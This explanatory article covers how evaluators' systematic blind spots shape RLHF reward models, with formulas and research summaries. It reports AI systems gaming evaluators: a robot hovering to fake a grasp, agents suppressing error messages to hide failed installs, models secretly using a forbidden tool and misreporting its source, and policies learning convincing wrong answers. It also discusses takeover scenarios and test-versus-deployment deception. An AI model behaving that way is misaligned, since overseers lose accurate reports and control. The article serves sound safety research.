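# How evaluators' blind spots become part of learned reward models

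## How a reward model learns from human judgements, and what a blind spot is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Engineers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would choose, and the system under training learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, and credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method's present form.

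Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026) explains that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also fine-tune models on example answers and use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right. RLHF covers the qualities that no program can check, so its results depend on the judgements of evaluators, who may be paid raters, experts or ordinary users. A blind spot is something that matters to the quality of an output but that evaluators repeatedly miss or misjudge in the same direction.

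### From choices to scores to behaviour

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They first collect preference pairs, for which an evaluator reads a request and two outputs and picks the better output. Most people find this easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a current source. The evaluator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. It was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't record why the evaluator chose it.

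Next the developers fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of output y for request x. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time, while an output that scores 1 higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88%. The difference between two scores equals the log-odds of preferring one output to the other. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on these differences.

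To find the scores, the developers minimise a loss over all n pairs:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the request in pair i, wᵢ is the output the evaluator preferred and lᵢ is the one the evaluator rejected. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred output scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula has no term for whether the preferred output was true, safe or useful, so the evaluator's label is its only information about which output is better.

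Finally the developers train the policy, the model that produces the outputs, to score well. They also limit how far it may drift from where it started, because a reward model is an imperfect guide and a policy that moves too far can come to exploit its faults. The usual objective is to choose the policy π that maximises, on average over requests,

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of outputs y that the policy π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β reduces the penalty for drift, so the policy can move further from π₀ to get higher scores.

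This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the basis of their analysis:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Each output's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by e raised to β times its score, then divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one. Practical training algorithms only approximate this. Developers can also apply pressure without retraining through best-of-N selection, which means drawing N outputs from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger N increases the pressure, as a larger β does.

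### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Most evaluator mistakes do little harm. Suppose every pair contains one sound answer and one flawed answer, and hurried evaluators pick the sound one 70% of the time. Their mistakes are random. The loss is smallest when the model's predicted probability matches the observed 70%, so the model learns to score the sound answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Careful evaluators would have produced a larger gap, but the sound answer still scores higher.

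Now suppose evaluators tend to reward the flaw and pick the flawed answer 60% of the time. The same calculation puts the flawed answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, about 0.41. This is the reward gap, the average score of outputs with the flaw minus the average score of outputs without it. A million more labels from the same evaluators would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not change the gap itself.

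*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the harmless kind of error by training two sizes of reward model on 160,800 preference pairs published by the AI company Anthropic, with a random share of the labels swapped. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average lead of preferred outputs in the smaller model; halving it in the larger model took about 33%. With 30% swapped, the smaller model still ranked more than 61% of fresh pairs as the original evaluators had. Its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. As more labels were swapped, the models became less confident but did not learn reversed preferences.

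It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the narrowest leads, the signal almost vanished, but swapping the same number among clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. Wu's best-of-N test is perhaps more worrying for anyone relying on the scores to detect problems. With half the labels swapped, picking the top-scoring of N outputs did no better than picking at random, even with N as high as 64, yet the scores of the chosen outputs rose steadily as N grew.

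Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent evaluators skewed the ratings in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would have left the averages roughly unchanged, so some of what looks like carelessness is systematic bias.

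A lean can affect the reward model even if it is small and only some evaluators share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which a fraction f of labels comes from evaluators whose choices have shifted by δ, for instance because of distressing working conditions. The overall preference probability then moves by f·δ. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap is about 0.12. The paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet measured this shift in a real RLHF system. The same arithmetic applies whatever causes the shared lean.

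### From a 60% preference to 94% of outputs

A reward gap as small as 0.41 can have a large effect if training applies enough pressure. By the exact solution above, each unit of pressure β multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by e^0.41, or about 1.5. Suppose flawed answers make up 20% of the starting model's outputs, which is odds of one to four. At a pressure of 5, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and flawed answers become about 65% of outputs. At a pressure of 10, they become about 94%.

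For comparison, when evaluators err in no consistent direction, their choices multiply the odds of a flawed answer by 3/7 for each unit of pressure.

| Optimisation pressure β | Flawed share if evaluators pick the sound answer 70% of the time | Flawed share if evaluators pick the flawed answer 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 65% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 94% |

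The same training nearly eliminates the flaw in one column and makes it the normal behaviour in the other. The evaluators preferred the flaw three times in five, but the policy ends up producing it more than nine times in ten. Even the 53-to-47 split would raise the flaw's share from 20% of outputs to about 45% at a pressure of 10.

These figures are hypothetical. They are based on the assumptions that every flawed answer outscores every sound one by the same amount and that training reaches the ideal solution. Real scores vary widely within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule that a flaw spreads when it is overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring outputs.

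### Labels that look correct on individual cases

A blind spot can consist entirely of labels that look correct individually, meaning that the evaluator could defend each one given what was on the screen and the time allowed. The problem is that the errors among them are all in the same direction. An auditor who judges whether each label was reasonable on its own may well approve every one, because this pattern only shows across many labels.

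Agreement between evaluators does not protect against blind spots, because people who share a blind spot agree with one another. A larger workforce does not protect against them either if its members work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 48 independent evaluators.

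Asking evaluators to explain their choices is of limited help, because a sensible-sounding reason is weak evidence that a label is right. In another of his experiments, Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and then, on some trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if it were their choice. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

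Evaluators can fail in this way because they cannot see a flaw, cannot judge it, or like it. The problems Casper and colleagues catalogue fit this division fairly well. They also classify each problem as tractable, meaning that better practice could address it within RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp.

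An evaluator cannot see a flaw that the material on the screen doesn't show. For example, a camera view may not show whether a robot hand is holding an object or only hovering in front of it. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, and in principle one can show evaluators more. They add that too little time or attention has much the same effect as missing information.

Evaluators sometimes cannot judge an output even when they can see all the relevant information. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They call this problem fundamental and expect it to get worse as systems begin to outperform the people who check them.

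Sometimes evaluators notice the feature and prefer it, as when a response agrees with their own opinion or sounds confident. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not the same as quality. Casper and colleagues consider evaluators' harmful opinions a tractable problem, because developers can choose and instruct evaluators differently, but they consider the possibility of misleading evaluators a fundamental one.

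One way to tell these apart is to imagine pointing out the flaw to the evaluator. An evaluator who could not see it changes the label at once, one who could not judge it needs an explanation or an expert, and one who likes it may keep the label. Real cases mix these. For example, a confident tone is most persuasive to someone who cannot check the claim.

### Yudkowsky's argument, and whether biased ratings would be fatal

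In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the problem in general terms in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He starts from the premise that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns faithfully from their feedback therefore learns a wrong description of what they want. The best predictor of their answers also predicts their errors, so it correctly gives higher scores to outputs that cause those errors.

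This restates the 60% example in words, and it is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill those people. He gives part of the reason in the neighbouring items, where he argues that some outputs earn high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters (item 18), and that nobody knows how to train a system to care about things in the world rather than its inputs and rewards (item 19).

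A reward model fitted to biased ratings will be wrong in some cases, and people will lose something as a result. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Eli Tyre asked why a model that is a little off, in a predictable direction, should be a catastrophe.

Wentworth answered that human ratings are wildly wrong about some situations, rather than a little off everywhere, and that a strong optimiser will find those situations. A reward model that was roughly right everywhere would, in his view, be fine. He also argued that whenever getting high ratings conflicts with human welfare during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward, so training favours a system that aims at the ratings. Such a system, once powerful and at large, might stage whatever the raters' cameras record, or lock the raters into machines that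 press the approval button.

Tyre objected that training would penalise that sort of behaviour. He argued that a system might learn simple rules against hurting people early on, before it had a detailed model of how ratings are produced, and that those rules might last. Wentworth replied that a capable system could tell a simulated test from the real thing and behave well only in the test. Tyre followed the reasoning but remained unsure, partly because GPT-4, then the leading model, looked to him more like a collection of overlapping habits than a planner with a single goal. The two agreed that this particular problem would largely disappear if raters knew everything.

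Readers of the dialogue pointed out that selecting very hard for high ratings still yields very good outcomes if each rating is the true value plus an independent error, and extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. Another reader replied that these errors are not independent of the true value. That seems right for blind spots, where the errors occur on particular kinds of output.

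Image classifiers can stay accurate with twenty wrong labels for every right one, but only while the right label is more common than any single wrong one. A blind spot like the 60% case above fails that condition, so the classifiers' accuracy doesn't support the optimists' argument that a few biased ratings may hardly matter.

The other argument is that the drift penalty keeps a policy close to a starting model whose behaviour is already familiar. The penalty depends on how unusual an output is for the starting model, not how harmful it is, so it works well against bizarre outputs but badly against common flaws. If the starting model produces an output once in a million tries, a policy that always produces it has a drift of ln 1,000,000, or nearly 14. If the starting model gives a flawed answer 20% of the time, a policy that always gives it has a drift of only ln 5, about 1.6. On this reckoning,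 drift limits offer real protection against threats and bribes to raters, which are the sort of behaviour the fatal scenarios need, but very little against ordinary errors that the starting model already makes.

Whether biased ratings could be fatal thus depends on how hard future systems optimise and what they come to aim at, and neither side has settled that. Experimenters can already test the milder claim, that training can make a shared error more common, if they have a better measure of quality than the ratings used in training. This could be a fact hidden from the evaluators, a program's behaviour on further tests, or a later outcome. Without such a measure, they can't distinguish a policy that has learned to exploit a blind spot from one that has improved.

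## The robot hand and the hidden error message

One of the first demonstrations of RLHF produced a simple example of a blind spot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method that the company developed with DeepMind's safety team to teach simulated robots from comparisons of video clips. An evaluator watched two clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal. As the robot trained, the system kept showing the evaluator new pairs, mostly ones for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

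Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which made an empty hand look like a successful grasp. The evaluators saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, in which a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand holding one. They had good reason to prefer such a clip to one in which the hand plainly missed. The reward model therefore learned to give high scores to the appearance of a grasp, which is presumably easier to produce than a real one.

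Asking evaluators about the pairs where the reward model is uncertain offers little protection here, because a trick that evaluators consistently reward doesn't make the model uncertain.

The developers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, and OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem. The evidence is an animation and a few sentences, with no count of how often the robot used the trick or how many evaluators it fooled, but the mechanism is clear. The remedy depended on the developers noticing the trick and knowing what information the picture lacked.

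### A failed installation that looks like a partial success

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a general theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened. These evaluators are otherwise close to ideal, in that they know what they value and choose between two runs as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Because they have to guess at what they cannot see, they rate a run by the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. The theory does not cover evaluators who see everything but lack the time to check it. It also leaves out consequences that unfold after the interaction ends, as *RLHS* (2025) points out.

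Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an AI agent that installs software. It first installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. If the agent runs the usual install command, the log shows whether the installation worked. The agent can also add `2> /dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages but not normal ones.

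Installing the driver is worth +1, a working CUDA installation +10, and a failed one −5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further h points, because the evaluator would rather know about it. A run is therefore worth 1 − 5 = −4 if CUDA fails visibly and −4 − h if the failure is hidden.

Suppose an evaluator compares two failed runs. One log shows that the driver is installed and that CUDA produced an error, so the evaluator correctly rates that run at −4. The other log shows only that the driver is installed. An evaluator who assumes the agent stopped there rates this run at +1, although its true value is −5 when h = 1. This evaluator would prefer the run with the hidden error about 99% of the time, compared with only 27% for someone who knew what had happened.

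Suspicion helps less than one might expect. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability q that a driver-only log conceals a failure, the rating of that log is

1 − q·(5 + h)

This is higher than −4 whenever q is below 5/(5 + h). With h = 1 the threshold is 83%, so even an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, because the short log leaves some chance that nothing went wrong. The threshold falls as evaluators object more strongly to concealment, reaching 20% at h = 20.

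Training then favours whichever habit gets the highest average rating. The table shows these averages with h = 1 for two of the settings that Lang and colleagues tested. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion q is 50%. In the other, it installs successfully one time in ten and q is 90%.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value (50% success) | Evaluator's rating (q = 50%) | True value (10% success) | Evaluator's rating (q = 90%) |
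|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the best habit is to try it and leave errors visible, but suppressing them gets a higher rating. When it rarely succeeds, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But stopping produces the same log as a hidden failure, so the suspicious evaluator rates stopping at −4.4. The habit with the highest rating is then to try installing CUDA with errors visible, even though it will probably fail, because this shows that the agent is not hiding anything.

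Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training reward models on a simulated evaluator's choices. When CUDA succeeded half the time, the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the threshold the formula predicts.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two columns of ratings go wrong in different ways, and Lang and colleagues define a failure for each. Let G(s) be the true value of a run s and G_obs(s) the evaluator's rating of it. The overestimation error and the underestimation error are

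E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if evaluators rate it higher on average and also overestimate its performance by more on average. Suppressing error messages in the 50% setting raises the average rating from 3.5 to 4.5 and the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.

A policy shows overjustification if, compared with another policy, its average true value is lower and its average underestimation error, the amount by which evaluators underrate it, is smaller. In the 10% setting, the pointless CUDA attempt removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next, but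 instead goes through every detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

Another of their examples shows how both failures can depend on how much the evaluator trusts a silent log. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can ask for a detailed log, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. If NumPy installs successfully half the time and the evaluator deducts one point for the long log, the agent's behaviour should switch when the evaluator gives a silent log a 30% chance of meaning success. A more trusting evaluator teaches the agent to skip NumPy and take credit for installing it, while a less trusting one teaches it to produce the long log. Neither evaluator gets the ordinary installation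 with a silent log that they want.

These definitions don't require the policy to intend anything. Lang and colleagues use "deception" to mean systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and a policy can do that simply because training rewarded the runs that evaluators overrated.

Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- What the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise.
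- The evaluator chooses by believed value, as described above.
- The developers have unlimited comparisons and treat them as if the evaluator had seen everything.
- Training finds a policy with the highest possible average rating.

Suppose the policy with the highest rating has a lower true value than the best policy, which is rated below it. By the theorem, the top-rated policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the policy with the highest true value.

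The proof is short. For any run, the rating minus the true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Writing J_obs for a policy's average rating, J for its average true value, and bars for averages over its runs, this gives

J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-rated one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the rating rises with it, which is deceptive inflation, and if underestimation falls, the true value falls with it, which is overjustification.

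This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it gives the direction of the error but not its size. A partial view may do no harm if the best-rated policy is also the best one. A flattering rating doesn't prove failure either. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which evaluators overrate the best available policy, and others in which they underrate an inferior one. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

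Evaluators could in principle avoid the problem by reasoning better, if they knew exactly how the policy behaves. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tries CUDA with errors suppressed would recognise every driver-only log as a failure, and with perfect reasoning the average ratings would be correct. Real evaluators don't know exactly how the policy behaves, and its behaviour changes during training.

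Better labelling is not always enough either. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example that fits the robot hand. Suppose a successful grasp looks identical to a hand hovering in front of the ball, and attempts to grasp sometimes visibly miss. If evaluators consistently prefer the picture of a held ball, the best policy is to hover, because hovering always produces that picture. If they consistently prefer a visible miss, the policy learns to miss. No consistent way of labelling the pictures makes grasping the best choice. The white lines could solve this because they changed the pictures.

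### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers cannot show evaluators everything, they might still interpret the feedback more carefully. Ordinary RLHF applies a rating to what the policy actually did. Lang and colleagues propose applying it to what the evaluator thought the policy had done. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an evaluator prefers log o to log o′ is

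σ(Σₛ B(s | o)·G(s) − Σₛ B(s | o′)·G(s))

Here B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to run s after seeing log o, and each sum is over all possible runs. In the 50% setting, the evaluator rates a driver-only log at −2. Ordinary RLHF would learn a value of −2 for both stopping and hiding a failure. The revised method looks for values whose equally weighted average is −2, such as 1 for stopping and −5 for hiding a failure.

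Lang and colleagues compared the two methods in four settings with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the revised method found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck. In the fourth setting, the 50% one in the table, the agent still learned to suppress errors.

It failed there because the same feedback can fit several different sets of values. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and both versions are worth 11. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, the feedback determines only their average, 11. Values of 1 for the ordinary success and 21 for the suppressed one would fit just as well, however many comparisons were collected, and a policy trained on those values would always suppress errors.

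The general result is that a set of values G̃ fits the feedback as well as the true values G exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

The constant c is harmless because adding the same amount to every run changes no decision. G′ is a change in values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log, such as subtracting 10 from one kind of success and adding 10 to the other. It must also be a change that rewards for individual steps could produce. In the NumPy example, only a change of zero meets both conditions, so the feedback determines the true values. Where ambiguity remains, a learning algorithm can arrive at values that fit all the feedback but lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

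The method also requires someone to know the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values. But they acknowledge that nobody forms a probability for every possible state of a complicated computer system, and that beliefs differ between evaluators.

Evaluators' beliefs can also be easy to shift. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied evaluators' beliefs about what a system can do, rather than about what it has just done. In their example, a car can take a short route along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly may prefer the short route, but if the car drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. In an experiment, they used simple priming to change people's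 beliefs about a system's abilities, and the people's preferences changed significantly. This supports the idea that beliefs shape feedback, but it also suggests that a belief model fitted under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to make the task more manageable by representing a belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each one is present. For the robot hand, the evaluator believes the feature "ball grasped" is present, so approval of the clip should count in favour of grasping rather than hovering. They also show that a broader model can be enough, without an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, if it covers the combinations of beliefs and values the evaluator might have.

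In practice, Lang and Forré propose taking these features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. During training, the reward model would receive only what the evaluator saw, but it would later score the policy on the full record. If it had learned to reward grasping, and could detect from the full record that the hand was empty, it would give the trick a low score. Nobody has shown that a reward model would generalise in this way, and they offer the idea as a direction for research.

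Another option is to ask the policy itself what happened out of sight. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that even if feedback during training is always correct, no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honest answers. A system that reports what it believes and a system that predicts what evaluators would accept can give identical answers throughout training, then differ on a question that the evaluators get wrong. The proof does not show that the dishonest system is the more likely outcome.

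### Tests on language models

The installation example is deliberately tiny, with a handful of possible runs and a simulated evaluator. Later experiments on language models tested only parts of the theory.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured false beliefs directly. In one of their four tasks, a model tried to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to view a house. The researchers knew the house's true features and tracked how far the buyer's beliefs strayed from them. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tried. Multi-turn reinforcement learning reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Their method works because they have a short list of facts to check the buyer's beliefs against, which developers often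 lack for open-ended work.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested what happens when the reward depends only on the final result. They gave three small language models questions to answer by searching, and a tool that revealed the correct answers but that the models were forbidden to use. Training that rewarded only success at the task raised the models' use of the tool from fewer than 1% of questions to more than 99%. On 5% to 15% of questions, the trained models also presented the result as if it came from an ordinary search.

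This experiment used an automatic score instead of human evaluators, so it shows what can happen when a reward ignores hidden steps, not how people judge what they cannot see. The results also varied by task. In a role-playing test, the same kind of training reduced one model's deception rate from 69% to 31%.

Li and colleagues then added a monitor, another language model that read the full record and reported rule-breaking, and trained it alongside the policy. All three models stopped using the forbidden tool and answered 38% to 47% of the questions without it. With a fixed monitor, the models still used the tool on 37% to 100% of questions.

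## Answers and programs that convince hurried checkers

Evaluators can also miss a visible flaw because they have too little time to look for it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that hurried evaluators may rely on rules of thumb and surface features. They suggest setting realistic time limits, reviewing unusually fast judgements and not paying people in ways that penalise care. They also suggest letting evaluators answer "unsure", since a forced choice may not reflect any preference.

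Hurried evaluators share a blind spot when they take the same shortcuts. Suppose a program gives wrong results on 30% of possible inputs and an evaluator has time for three tests. If the evaluator picks inputs at random, the program passes all three tests 34% of the time. But if evaluators always try small, simple inputs and the program fails only on large ones, it passes every time, however many evaluators check it.

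In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that a checking model would accept. Over successive rounds, its errors became more localised, and human contractors with limited time found them harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

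### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In the reading task, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 15 minutes' reading. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established the correct answers.

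In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's unit tests, which compare its output with the correct output. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

The evaluators were fairly well qualified. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they recruited 10 computer science and engineering students with Python experience. They dropped other recruits who performed poorly or carelessly in practice rounds, and they paid evaluators more for correct decisions.

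They trained policies with three different rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for reading learned from earlier evaluators' verdicts on answers and arguments. Those evaluators had no time limit.
- A general reward model, also for reading, learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts.
- The programming reward was a rule. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

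The programming rule agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished policies. Nobody hurried the evaluators whose labels were used for the task-specific reward model, so hurry can't explain those labels. The experiment tests whether a policy trained on an imperfect reward also becomes better at fooling hurried people, but not whether hurried labelling teaches a policy to mislead.

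### More approval without more correct answers

For each task, evaluators judged the policy's outputs on 250 questions, both before and after training. They didn't know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice. True accuracy barely changed, but approval rose in all three set-ups.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
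| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The third row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means that the errors had become more convincing, not more numerous. The evaluators also did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

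In the reading task, both versions of the policy invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. It defended one answer throughout, while the earlier version sometimes switched from one to the other. The trained version's arguments also contained plausible quotations and statistics, real passages taken out of context, and gaps in reasoning that were easy to miss. One argument about academic publishing included made-up economic figures, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing.

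The trained policy's wrong programs tended to pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier version's usually failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and they contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. In one case the evaluator approved the trained policy's program, which passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but rejected the earlier version's, which passed 58.3%.

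Wen and colleagues also trained policies using true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the convincing errors, but it doesn't show what was wrong with those rewards.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the reading task, both reward models scored the policy's answer and argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

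The policy also lacked information during training because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as insufficient to answer the question. With so little information, a policy can do little except guess and argue well. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained policies chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

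They then corrected the set-up with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, which required a newer language model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

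This is a strong objection to the reading results, but it doesn't fully explain them. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or instructions must therefore have mattered too, so they go too far when they say the missing information entirely accounts for the pattern. Their test is also narrow, because a policy that gains approval while its accuracy stays flat would pass it, and that is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

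The corrected experiment had no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the policy's remaining errors became more convincing. Even if they did, the harm would probably be smaller. If evaluators accept 70% of wrong answers, as they did after the original training, they would accept a wrong answer on about 35% of questions from a policy that is right half the time, and on about 20% from a policy that is right 72% of the time.

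The task-specific reward model was missing the same passage, so the same objection applies to its results, although nobody has rerun that experiment. The programming experiment had milder faults. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. The critics did not run a corrected version, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

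The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that nobody had told the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. The last point is fair, but the first is less convincing, because someone with three minutes can still look up a quotation, while a reward model without the passage cannot. An appendix to the paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the main text presents the set-up as standard practice and does not discuss the omission.

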